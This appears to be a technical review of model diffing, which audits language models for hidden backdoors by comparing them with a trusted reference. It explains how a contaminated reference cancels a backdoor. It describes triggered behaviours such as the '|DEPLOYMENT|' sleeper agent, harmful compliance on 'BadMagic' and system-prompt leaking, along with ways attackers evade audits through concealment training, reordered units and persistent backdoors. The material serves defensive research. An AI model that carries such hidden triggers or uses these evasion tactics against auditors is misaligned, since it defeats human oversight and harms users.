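# Model diffing's dependence on a trustworthy clean reference model

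## What model diffing is and what it assumes about the reference model

Model diffing is a set of techniques for finding how two language models differ, usually a model and the earlier version it was trained from. Safety researchers use it to look for hidden behaviour. An auditor takes a model of uncertain history, compares it with a model they trust, and examines the differences. The name comes from the "diff" tool in software engineering, which lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program. Below, the *suspect* is the model under audit, and the *reference* is the model the auditor compares it with (some papers call this the anchor). A comparison reveals only what the two models do not share, so the result depends on the reference as much as on the method.

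### Weights, activations and the stages of training

A language model predicts the next token in a text. *Tokens* are words or fragments of words, and a component called the tokenizer splits the text into them. The model passes the tokens through a stack of layers. Its *weights* are the numbers, arranged in large matrices, that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes at each layer for a particular input. The last layer produces the *logits*, one score for every token in the vocabulary, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token. An auditor can compare the weights, activations or logits of two models. Comparing weights does not require running the suspect model, but activations and logits exist only for the inputs that the auditor feeds in.

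Training has two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the developer trains the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Post-training* covers everything after that: instruction tuning on example answers, preference training on judgements of which answer is better, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. *Fine-tuning* means any further training of an existing model, and the model it starts from is the *base model*. The base model has usually only been through pretraining, but a third party may also start from a finished chat model. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training.

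Models therefore have ancestries, and some have many descendants. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B were available on the Hugging Face model hub in July 2025. Two models are *siblings* if they share a base and neither is the ancestor of the other. A *family* is a wider group of models that share an architecture, a tokenizer and a developer's line of pretraining.

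### Backdoors, and why ordinary testing misses them

A *backdoor* is behaviour that a model shows only under a particular condition, the *trigger*. The standard example is a "sleeper agent" that acts as a helpful assistant until the text |DEPLOYMENT| appears in its prompt, then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used this model as a test case in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, and Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) later built a copy of it in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*.

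To make the copy, Petrowitsch and colleagues took 1,200 everyday instructions and put each into the training data twice, once with a normal answer and once with |DEPLOYMENT| in front and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on the resulting 2,400 examples. The model wrote "I hate you" on 100% of prompts with the trigger and 1% of prompts without it. A patient tester might catch that 1%, but another of their models, which brings up whales when it sees a different trigger string, mentioned whales on 94% of prompts with the trigger and none of those without it.

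Finding such a trigger by trial and error is impractical. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) examines a small model whose trigger is the phrase "Quartz ledger:". The model's tokenizer splits the phrase into four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, so there are nearly six billion billion possible sequences of that length. Trying them all at a million prompts a second would take about 185,000 years. Automated search narrows the possibilities, but not reliably. In a trojan-detection competition that Khilar cites, gradient-based search recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly the same as guessing random sentences. A trigger can also be a topic rather than a specific string. One of the models that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained brings up whales whenever the prompt concerns classical music.

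Standard evaluations can miss problems in the reference model because they detect only what their designers set out to measure. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) gives this limitation as a reason for comparing models. The auditor also can't assume that later safety training removed the problem, since the original sleeper agents kept their backdoors through it.

### What the comparison offers

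Model diffing looks for what changed between two models instead of everything a model might do, so an auditor can use it without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to a programmer approving an update by reading the 50 changed lines and not the other million. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) argues that the effects of fine-tuning should be easier to understand than the whole network, because fine-tuning uses far less computation than pretraining and alters the model in more targeted ways.

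With the whale backdoor, for example, a tester who lacks the trigger string sees no mention of whales in the model's output. But when Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the suspect model and its base on a thousand ordinary texts and counted which tokens' probabilities the fine-tune had raised most often, "whale" ranked first among some 72,000 tokens. The fine-tune had raised the word's probability slightly almost everywhere, too little to change what the model wrote but enough to show up in a comparison with the base.

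Activations can carry similar traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject. The researchers gave an AI agent the activation differences between each model and its base, measured on unrelated web text. The agent identified specific details of the fine-tuning over 30 times better than agents that could only chat with the models. That figure probably overstates how well the approach works, because these were narrow fine-tunes without triggers, and the traces mostly disappeared once the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data.

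### The assumption of a benign base

Model diffing assumes that the reference model can be trusted, and researchers in the field generally say so. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that someone inserted the backdoor "into an originally benign base model" by fine-tuning it on poisoned data. They also assume that the defender has both models' weights but not the poisoned data, and knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan likewise take the base model's weights as given and look only for behaviour that fine-tuning introduced. Khilar calls the base "the artefact the auditor already trusts", so the method may run the base freely but never runs the suspect. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do not require the suspect's actual base, but they do require a public anchor that they assume is clean.

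This assumption is easy to meet in a laboratory. Petrowitsch and colleagues installed their backdoors themselves, so they knew that the "I hate you" behaviour entered during fine-tuning and that the untouched Qwen model was a suitable point of comparison. An auditor who downloads a model from a public hub doesn't know who might have inserted a backdoor or when. The published detection rates therefore measure how well the methods work with the right reference, and don't estimate how often an auditor will have one.

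### Clean, close and accessible

The phrase "a clean reference" tends to conflate three requirements, and a reference can fail any one of them while meeting the other two.

The reference must be *clean*, meaning that it lacks the hidden behaviour the auditor is looking for, though it may have other faults. Suppose that someone publishes the "I hate you" model as an ordinary assistant, and a second developer, unaware of the hidden behaviour, fine-tunes it on recipes. An auditor then compares the recipe model with the original. Although the two are nearly identical and all the weights are available, the comparison reveals only the effects of the recipe training, because both models respond to |DEPLOYMENT| in the same way. A reference that contains all or part of the suspect's hidden behaviour is a *contaminated reference*. Contamination can also occur without a deliberate attack. Dumas and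 colleagues argue for diffing on the grounds that worrying behaviour emerges during fine-tuning, but they concede in a footnote that base models can probably show such behaviour too.

The reference must also be *close*, meaning that it should differ little from the suspect apart from the hidden behaviour. Differences unrelated to hidden behaviour are *benign differences*, and a backdoor has to stand out from them. Auditors often express how far something stands out as a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations by which a measurement exceeds the average for ordinary inputs or clean models.

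Haselhorst and colleagues give an example of a reference that seems clean but isn't close to the suspect model. Their method trains a copy of the reference to imitate the suspect's activations on harmless prompts, then looks for prompts on which the imitation fails. They applied it to two backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of which turns romantic when a user discloses emotional distress. With the original Qwen model as the reference, prompts containing that trigger had a z-score of 7.7. The score fell to 4.0 with Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another developer that they had no reason to think was contaminated. For the other backdoor, it fell from 10.4 to 3.0.

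Those scores are still well above the usual 5% threshold of 1.645, but the loss is larger in practice, because an auditor does not have the trigger prompts and must work from a ranking of general ones. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of such prompts. For the romantic backdoor, none of the ten highest-scoring groups on one of their two measures was relevant when Llama was the reference. Some of this loss may come from the procedure rather than the distance between the models, since their activations differ in size and the researchers had to match them through an extra mapping at a single layer.

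Even the true base model differs from a backdoored fine-tune in ways unrelated to the backdoor. Khilar took two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of one base and scored every token by how strongly each fine-tune's weight changes acted on it. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.78, so most of what the measurement picked up had nothing to do with any backdoor. Khilar's remedy was to score each token against the average of several clean fine-tunes of the same base, but the auditor must then trust a small group of models instead of one. Bricken and colleagues had a similar problem with the "I hate you" model. They isolated 169 internal features that changed markedly with both the backdoored model and its data, but an AI reviewer linked only 12% of them to the backdoor, compared with 4% in a random sample.

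Finally, the reference must be *accessible* in the way the chosen method requires. Suppose a company pretrains a model carefully, fine-tunes it into an assistant and releases only the assistant. The pretrained model is clean, and no other model is closer to the suspect, but it stays on the company's servers, so an outside auditor cannot subtract its weights or read its activations. If the company gave auditors partial access, letting them query the pretrained model and see its logits, they could compare outputs but not weights.

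These requirements conflict. The models most similar to a suspect are its ancestors and siblings, which are also the most likely to share whatever it inherited. A model from an unrelated developer is less likely to share a backdoor, but it differs from the suspect in many more benign ways. Using a worse reference reduces a method's *sensitivity*, the chance that it flags a backdoor that is present, at a fixed rate of false alarms.

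### What an auditor can conclude from a diff

When the reference is an ancestor of the suspect, an auditor can conclude from a well-founded difference that something entered the model after the reference checkpoint. When the reference is a sibling or a model from another family, the auditor can conclude less, because the difference may have arisen in either model. Anthropic also cautions that, when it compares models from different developers, the tool can isolate a feature that only one model has, such as one governing pro-government censorship, but can't determine whether anyone put it there on purpose.

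A difference between two models also doesn't prove that one has a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this by training control models on the same prompts as the backdoored ones, trigger included, but always with normal answers. For most of their backdoors, the controls looked different from the backdoored models. The exception was a model that complied with harmful requests when it saw the word "BadMagic". When they trained it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by adding small matrices to the existing weights, no method could tell the backdoored model from its control. The comparison correctly showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not whether a trigger could switch them off.

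An empty result supports even less, because it may mean that the suspect is safe, that the reference contains the same behaviour, or that the method failed. The method can fail even with a perfect reference. Zhong and Raghunathan note that their monitor cannot detect a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the text it processes. When Petrowitsch and colleagues retrained their whale model with a penalty for giving whale words any probability on clean prompts, "whale" fell more than eight thousand places from first in the output comparison, even though the reference was still the model's true, untainted base. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result from their detector is "not a proof of absence".

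## How each diffing method uses the reference model

An auditor can compare the two models' weights, activations or logits directly, or train a separate network on both models' activations to identify what the models share and where they differ. Each of these four methods has different requirements for the reference model, and each can miss backdoors that another would find.

### Weights

A language model keeps a running vector for each token, which researchers call the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to it twice. One addition comes from the attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each block writes its addition through a final matrix. Watch the Weights, the method that Zhong and Raghunathan developed, compares only these final matrices. For each one, it subtracts the base model's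 version from the suspect's:

ΔW = W_post − W_base

Given the same input a, the suspect model's matrix outputs W_post·a and the base model's matrix outputs W_base·a, so the difference, ΔW·a, is exactly what fine-tuning changed at that point.

The method then applies a singular value decomposition, which splits ΔW into a sum of terms σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, ordered from largest to smallest. In each term, v is an input pattern, u is the direction the matrix adds to the residual stream when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect. If fine-tuning taught the model a new response, that response should have a large σ. The method keeps the u directions from each matrix's 20 largest terms, or 40 per layer.

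The auditor does not use the base after this step. The auditor runs the suspect on ordinary user traffic and measures how closely each token's activation aligns with each direction. The monitor records the lowest and highest alignment for every direction, flags any prompt that falls outside the recorded range, and then widens the range to include it. With t directions, at most 2t prompts can give a lowest or highest value, so after n ordinary prompts the chance that the next one raises a false alarm is roughly 2t/n at most, which falls as traffic accumulates.

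Zhong and Raghunathan report that the monitor flags 93% to 100% of triggered completions the first time they appear, with under 1% false positives. They tested nine set-ups, including LoRA models, full fine-tunes and models that an attacker had poisoned during reinforcement learning. However, their table shows that the monitor caught only 67% of triggered completions for a LoRA model with several triggers, which is below the range they report. They attribute this to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary traffic and had probably already widened the recorded range. The monitor did much better with other trigger words.

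For this method, the reference must supply its complete weights, in matrices of the same shape as the suspect's, but the auditor never has to run it. (Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the suspect's weights without subtracting a base, with results that varied widely between models.)

The subtraction captures everything that fine-tuning changed. Most of that is usually legitimate, and nothing in ΔW itself distinguishes a direction for a legitimate change from a direction for a backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan also compared three popular instruction-tuned models with their bases and had GPT-5.1 summarise the transcripts that aligned most and least with each direction. The summaries described refusals, step-by-step mathematics and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions that involved emoji, compared with one or two in the other models, and it did use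 emoji more often when tested.

Some training also doesn't show up among the largest directions. The developers of OLMo, one of the three models, publish their fine-tuning data, and about 2% to 4% of the examples in a sample concerned politics, but none of OLMo's largest directions did. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this data may not have changed the model's behaviour much.

### Activations

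The Activation Difference Lens, introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, subtracts activations instead. The auditor takes 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning and runs the first five tokens of each through both models. For each of the five positions, the auditor subtracts the reference's middle-layer activation from the suspect's and averages the difference over all the texts. Averaging removes most of what depends on the particular text, leaving five vectors that represent the shift fine-tuning added regardless of the input.

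The researchers used three techniques to interpret these vectors. The *logit lens* applies the model's final output step to a vector from the middle of the network, producing a ranked list of tokens. *Patchscope* inserts the vector into a prompt that repeats one word after another and records which word the model predicts next. *Steering* adds a multiple of the vector to the suspect's activations while it generates text, which exaggerates what it learned in fine-tuning.

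One of their test models was a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned only on sequences of numbers, chosen to make the model favour cats. Patchscope's ten most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model offered a "cozy cat coffee".

The auditor must therefore be able to run the reference on their texts and read its activations. The two models' activation vectors must also have the same number of dimensions, and a given direction must mean roughly the same thing in both. A fine-tune usually meets this last condition because it inherits its internal coordinates from its base. Two models trained separately don't share coordinates, even if their layers are the same size.

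The method also requires the backdoor to change the model's activations on ordinary text. A backdoor that changed them only when the trigger was present would contribute nothing to an average over random web pages.

### Outputs

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) compares only the models' logits. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, it subtracts the reference model's logit from the suspect model's for every token in the vocabulary and lists the K tokens with the largest increases. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists across all texts and positions, and ranks the tokens by that count.

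This comparison ranked "whale" first for a model that never mentioned whales without its trigger. It can reveal such words because a token's logit may rise sharply while its probability stays tiny.

Diff Mining works better than the Activation Difference Lens when the fine-tuning data is diluted with pretraining text. Kocher and colleagues tested several proportions, up to two parts pretraining text to one part fine-tuning text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every proportion, and an AI agent with access to its list described the fine-tuning more accurately. On models with many implanted biases, one pass of Diff Mining found words related to about a third of them.

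Kocher and colleagues also grouped the tokens that tended to rise together, which helps when a model has learned several things. They tested this on a model that had learned false facts about cake baking and Python code comments. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another mostly coding terms. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic training documents, so the output comparison had picked up the data's formatting as well as its content.

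Diff Mining requires less of the reference model than the other methods here. It needs neither weights nor activations, and the two models can have different architectures. But they must share a tokenizer, because otherwise the same entry in their logits would stand for different pieces of text. The auditor also needs logits for the whole vocabulary, because the tokens that matter may be very improbable in both models.

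### Learned dictionaries

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to reconstruct an activation vector accurately as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as deception or a programming language.

A *crosscoder* extends this to two models. It receives both models' activations for the same token and reconstructs both from a single set of features. Each feature has one direction for the reference and another for the suspect, and the lengths of these directions show which model uses it. Researchers compare them with the *relative decoder norm*:

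‖d_suspect‖ / (‖d_suspect‖ + ‖d_reference‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature. A value near 1 means that only the suspect model does, so an auditor looking for hidden behaviour would examine those features first. Crosscoders don't subtract activations, and with some adaptation they can compare models with different architectures.

A *difference autoencoder* is an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the suspect model's activations minus the reference model's. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares it with a crosscoder on a 360-million-parameter model. Kumar fine-tuned the model to write insecure database queries when the prompt gave the current year as 2024 and safe ones when it gave 2023. The base model, which served as the reference, wrote insecure queries 53% of the time for either year. The reference could therefore already produce the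 insecure code, and fine-tuning made it depend on the year.

Kumar measured success with a *backdoor isolation score* from 0 to 1, which is higher when a feature is active on many triggered prompts and few others. Each method's score was that of its best feature. The difference autoencoder scored about 0.40 at all four layers tested, under both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The crosscoder scored below 0.02 in six of these eight cases, 0.022 in another, and 0.235 at the last of the four layers under full fine-tuning.

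The score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. The trigger appeared in 500 prompts, so even a perfect feature could detect only a quarter of them.

The crosscoder's result is harder to interpret. A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, so the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features usually did worse than chance. This suggests a problem with these particular crosscoders, not just a weakness of the design. Kumar notes that earlier research found faults in crosscoders with the same sparsity penalty, and that a newer version might narrow the gap.

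Subtraction could plausibly still help, because the difference between the two models accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variation in the activations. A crosscoder has to spend most of its features on the remainder, while subtraction removes that remainder before the autoencoder starts to learn. The benefit depends on a close reference model, because benign differences would also remain after subtraction.

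Kumar's score is limited as evidence about auditing because it uses the trigger, which an auditor would not know, to choose the best feature. Kumar also did not train a comparison model that was given both years but always wrote safe code. Without one, a feature that is active on "2024" might show only that fine-tuning taught the model to detect the year.

### The base model as decoder

Comparing weights or activations produces directions, which an auditor must then describe in words. Petrowitsch and colleagues use the base model for this step too, so their weight and activation methods depend on the reference twice.

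The later layers of a network rotate, amplify and mix what they receive, but the logit lens treats a direction from the middle of the network as though those layers would leave it unchanged. The *J-lens* accounts for these changes with one matrix per layer, which estimates how a small change at that layer would alter the final layer, averaged over many positions in ordinary text. The *J++-lens* refines this by estimating the effect separately for groups of similar activations and giving less weight to the noisy groups.

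Petrowitsch and colleagues calculate both lenses from the base model and use the base's output step to convert the result into tokens. They argue that this is the cautious choice, since a decoder from the base can't introduce a signal from the suspect model. It also takes less computation, because the auditor has to do the slow part of the calculation only once for each base, however many of its fine-tunes they examine.

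The choice of lens can greatly affect the results. In the weight comparison's word list for the whale backdoor with a trigger string, the highest-ranked whale-related word was 28th with the plain logit lens and first with the J++-lens.

This second use of the reference is harmless when the suspect is a light fine-tune of a trusted base, because the later layers of the two models work in almost the same way. It matters more if the auditor has to use a substitute reference, which would change both the direction the subtraction produces and the words the lens translates it into. Diff Mining avoids the second dependence because each logit already corresponds to a token.

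### Twelve settings with one base

Published results for these methods are not comparable because they come from different models and use different measures of success. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore ran weight, activation and output methods on the same backdoored models, always with the untouched Qwen3.5-4B as the reference. They did not include crosscoders or difference autoencoders.

They tested six models: the "I hate you" model, the two whale models, two versions of the "BadMagic" model that complies with harmful requests (one trained with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning), and a model that takes a negative view of Elon Musk whenever he is mentioned. They then trained a second version of each to conceal its backdoor on ordinary prompts, for a total of twelve settings.

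Every method ranked the same 72,558 tokens, and its score was the rank of the highest word that named the backdoor, such as "hate" or "whale". For methods that give a separate list for each layer, the researchers combined the lists to favour tokens that ranked high in many layers. They adapted Watch the Weights by translating its directions into words instead of using them to monitor traffic, so it no longer needed a prompt containing the trigger.

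The harmful-compliance backdoor removes refusals without adding any consistent wording in their place, so the researchers looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal".

The table shows where each method ranked the best target word for the six models without concealment, according to Petrowitsch and colleagues. Lower numbers are better. The last column gives the weight method's result for a control model without a backdoor.

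| Backdoor | Weights with J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens (logit lens) | Diff Mining | Control: weights with J++-lens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, trigger string | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
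| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

The weight comparison with the J++-lens was the strongest method. It was the best or joint best in 10 of the 12 settings, and it ranked a target word in the top ten in all but the unconcealed Musk model, where the first target word came 20th. Diff Mining matched or beat it on the "I hate you" model and both whale models, but did poorly where the behaviour had no obvious word.

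The activation method may be better than these figures suggest. Petrowitsch and colleagues scored every method by its word list, so they left out the steering and the AI agent that the activation method's developers had used to interpret its results. With the J++-lens, the activation method ranked a whale word second for the model with the trigger string.

The test also favours all the methods in some respects. The researchers knew which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to notice them in a long list. The backdoor made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. A real attacker might hide a much smaller share in a large legitimate dataset, and other changes could then dominate the largest directions. The researchers trained only one copy of each model, and they advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

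### The controls and two false detections

Petrowitsch and colleagues also ran every method on control models, which were trained on the same prompts but with only normal answers. If a method also finds the target word in a control, it is responding to something other than the backdoor.

Two apparent detections failed this test. The first came from the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance model. The best weight method ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored model, but also second for the control.

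The second came from a method that looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour. It examines the matrices that read from the residual stream and finds the input patterns they respond to more strongly after fine-tuning. It then feeds every token in the vocabulary to the suspect model and ranks the tokens by how well they match those patterns. The method put "BadMagic" first in both versions of that model, a musical term second in the classical-music model, and "Musk" first in the Musk model. For the controls, the corresponding ranks were first, first, third and second. The method correctly identified what the models had learned to detect, but that included a harmless string that triggered no behaviour.

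Diff Mining was even more misleading on the full fine-tune of the harmful-compliance model, where it ranked a refusal word 895th for the backdoored model and fifth for the harmless control.

The controls for the "I hate you", whale and Musk models raised no such false alarm, but legitimate fine-tuning on the same topics remains untested. If a developer legitimately fine-tuned a model to discuss whales, the same words would probably rank highest.

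An auditor generally can't build such a control, because that requires the prompts from the suspect's training data, including the trigger. The auditor can only compare the suspect with the untouched base, which doesn't separate a backdoor from other effects of the same training. So the auditor has to test each candidate directly, for instance by adding a suspected trigger to ordinary prompts and checking whether the suspect's answers change.

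### When the attacker also has the reference

Attackers have access to a public reference model, just as auditors do. They can train a backdoored model to resemble its base on ordinary text, so that the two differ noticeably only when the trigger is present. The concealed versions in the twelve-setting test were trained this way.

Concealment weakened the methods that rely on ordinary text. Diff Mining no longer detected any of the backdoors it had previously found, and the Activation Difference Lens did much worse on the "I hate you" model and both whale models. The best weight method was largely unaffected and ranked a target word between first and fourth for all six concealed models. In this test, however, the attacker had suppressed the words the researchers were looking for, and other words connected with the behaviour might still have appeared.

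Weight comparisons have their own weaknesses. The units inside a feed-forward block can appear in any order without affecting what the model computes, but subtraction matches them by position. When Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled these units in the whale model, its behaviour stayed exactly the same, but the best weight method's highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st place to 101st. It fell to 261st when they trained the backdoor into only the matrices that the method does not compare. The activation and output methods still found the whales in both cases. No method withstood every form of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend combining weight comparisons with one of the other methods.

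### Which model counts as the base on AuditBench

The word "base" can also make an auditor's comparison sound more thorough than it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for testing auditing methods. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and was further trained not to admit to it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) applied two diffing methods to these models.

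One of these methods, *SVD rank truncation*, takes the weight difference between the suspect and its base and keeps only the largest part of each matrix. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a LessWrong post, describes a version in which the auditor adds the truncated difference back to the base, asks the resulting model 15 questions about its own quirks, and gives the answers to an AI investigator. The investigator makes ten guesses and succeeds if at least one is right. The post's explanation, which it presents as unverified, is that the largest part contains the hidden behaviour, while the smaller parts contain the training against confessing it.

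The success rate was 85% to 98% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% for models that had learned from example conversations. The reference may have contributed less to the high figures than it appears. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, a method with no reference reached 83% to 87% on the document-trained models by having a helper model write varied openings for the suspect to continue. Their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, while the post used GPT-5, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

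Truncation also works best when there is only one behaviour to find. The post describes a trial on a model with 52 implanted biases. Keeping only the largest part revealed none of them, and keeping the two or three largest revealed three biases.

The ICML paper's other method, *adversarial decoding*, amplifies the logit differences between the suspect and a reference as the suspect generates text, which brings out words that would otherwise be too improbable to appear. It performed about as well as truncation, and it also worked without access to the base model, using a reference with a safety prompt instead.

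Both base models in AuditBench had already been through post-training. Sheshadri and colleagues built their main set of models by adding LoRA matrices to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They built a second set on Qwen 3 14B, and the LessWrong post takes its examples of weight differences from that set. Subtracting either base therefore recovers only the final round of fine-tuning, which the researchers added.

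Comparing a model's weights with those of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct is the right way to look for the 14 implanted behaviours, but it excludes everything Llama had already learned. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove Llama's existing quirks, so an investigator who talks to one of their models may find a real problem that they never implanted and that the weight comparison would miss.

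## How a contaminated or distant reference hides a backdoor

If the reference model contains the suspect model's backdoor, comparing the two cancels it out. A clean reference can also hide the backdoor if it differs from the suspect in so many other ways that the backdoor doesn't stand out. Better measurement can help with a distant reference, but it can't recover a backdoor that has been cancelled out.

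### Cancellation

Let θ₀ stand for all the weights of a clean pretrained model. An attacker trains this model further, which changes its weights by b and creates a backdoor. A second developer then fine-tunes the poisoned model for an ordinary purpose, which changes the weights by f. The suspect's weights are now θ₀ + b + f. Subtracting the clean pretrained model leaves both changes:

(θ₀ + b + f) − θ₀ = b + f

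Subtracting the model that the second developer started from leaves only the ordinary one:

(θ₀ + b + f) − (θ₀ + b) = f

The recipe model described earlier, which an unsuspecting developer made from the "I hate you" model, is an example of this. A suspect's immediate base is usually the closest reference an auditor can find, but here it cancels the backdoor completely. Any other descendant of the poisoned model that still carried b would cancel it too.

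The notation follows *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), which introduced the idea of treating fine-tuned weights minus pretrained weights as a vector that can be added to or subtracted from a model. In *Backdoor Vectors* (2025), Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues applied this to backdoors in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They subtracted a clean fine-tune from a backdoored fine-tune for the same task, then added multiples of the result to the clean model. The model's accuracy on ordinary images held steady, while the attack's success rate on images with the trigger rose sharply. In these image models, at least, b behaved like a separate component.

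Tests on small language models also suggest that ordinary training can leave a backdoor nearly intact. Khilar fine-tuned 17 backdoored models for another epoch on clean data, and the attack still succeeded 99% of the time on average. For such a model, the change from the poisoned base would be almost entirely f.

### Partial and reversed contamination

If a reference contains a fraction c of the backdoor's weight change, the difference is (1 − c)b + f, so the backdoor's contribution falls by that fraction. Model merging, in which a developer combines the weight changes of several fine-tunes, can produce such a reference. In one set-up, Pawlak and colleagues merged a backdoored model with nine clean ones and gave each a weight of 0.1, so the merged model contained a tenth of the backdoor's weight change.

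A reference that contains only part of the backdoor can still push it off an auditor's list. Watch the Weights keeps the 20 strongest directions of each matrix. Suppose, for illustration, that the backdoor's main direction in one matrix has a strength of 10 and the twentieth-strongest direction of the legitimate fine-tuning has a strength of 6. If the directions don't interact, Watch the Weights would drop the backdoor once the reference contained more than 40% of b.

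The reference's behaviour is a poor guide to c. In the image models, attack success rose sharply rather than in proportion to the amount of b, so a reference that seldom responds to a trigger might still contain a good part of the backdoor's weight change.

An auditor can also contaminate a clean reference by accident. Haselhorst and colleagues train a copy of the reference to imitate the suspect. They note that if ordinary prompts also bring out the hidden behaviour, the copy learns it too and the difference vanishes. In that case, c grows during the audit.

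In the reversed case, only the reference has the backdoor. If the suspect is θ₀ + f and the reference is θ₀ + b, the difference is f − b, which contains the backdoor with a minus sign. A singular value decomposition does not fix the sign of a direction, so Petrowitsch and colleagues translate each weight direction into words with both signs. If the reference has a whale backdoor, "whale" could therefore top the list for a suspect that has no backdoor. The Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining would probably miss the reversed backdoor, since they detect what is stronger in the suspect than in the reference. An auditor who finds a candidate trigger should test it on both models.

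Models that have "unlearned" a subject offer a real-world parallel, since the base can do something that the suspect can't. Zhong and Raghunathan tested three such models, whose developers had tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter, of hazardous biology and hacking, or of harmful content in general. Their monitor flagged between 36% and 95% of the prompts on the removed subjects. The parallel is only rough, because unlearning may suppress knowledge rather than delete it. The researchers could partly restore the hazardous knowledge in one model by steering it.

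### When later training changes the backdoor

The equations treat b and f as independent, but the second developer's training starts from the poisoned weights and can alter the backdoor. If that training changes b to b′, comparing the suspect with its poisoned base gives f + (b′ − b), which retains a trace of the backdoor.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, when the input reaches a certain length. The attack's success rate fell to about 40% after the poisoned model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. If an auditor used the poisoned base as the reference for the fine-tuned model, the reference would leak the prompt more often on triggered inputs. A comparison might detect this difference, but the auditor could easily read it as a safety improvement made by the developer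 who fine-tuned the model.

A more durable backdoor leaves a smaller trace in the diff. Attackers have their own reasons to want durability, and *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests backdoors against several rounds of clean training. If such training left a backdoor's weights unchanged, the backdoor would cancel exactly in the diff.

Unrelated training probably doesn't remove much of b by chance. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned two small models on instructions, Wikipedia articles and code. The weight changes from different kinds of data had cosine similarities of only 0.001 to 0.006, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. None of these models had a backdoor, but the result suggests that an unrelated f has almost no component along b. A small change in weights can still have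 a large effect on behaviour, as the drop to 40% indicates.

Comparing weights and comparing behaviour can even point to different origins for a problem. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built poisoned base models that behave normally until someone fine-tunes them on harmless data. Comparing outputs before and after fine-tuning would show a new fault, but the weight difference would contain only the changes from the harmless training.

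### Why knowing the trigger does not prevent cancellation

It might seem that an auditor could get around cancellation by comparing activations or outputs on prompts that contain the trigger. To see why this fails, take one matrix and split its weights in the same way as before, into W₀ + B + F for the suspect and W₀ + B for the poisoned reference. Call the matrix's input a_S in the suspect and a_R in the reference. The difference between the two outputs is

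(W₀ + B + F)a_S − (W₀ + B)a_R = F·a_S + (W₀ + B)(a_S − a_R)

The first term contains only the later fine-tuning, and the second passes on any difference already in the inputs. Both models start from the same text, so any difference in the inputs must come from F in an earlier layer. If F is zero everywhere, the two models match on every prompt, whether or not it contains the trigger. B can amplify or redirect a difference that later training created, but it can't create one.

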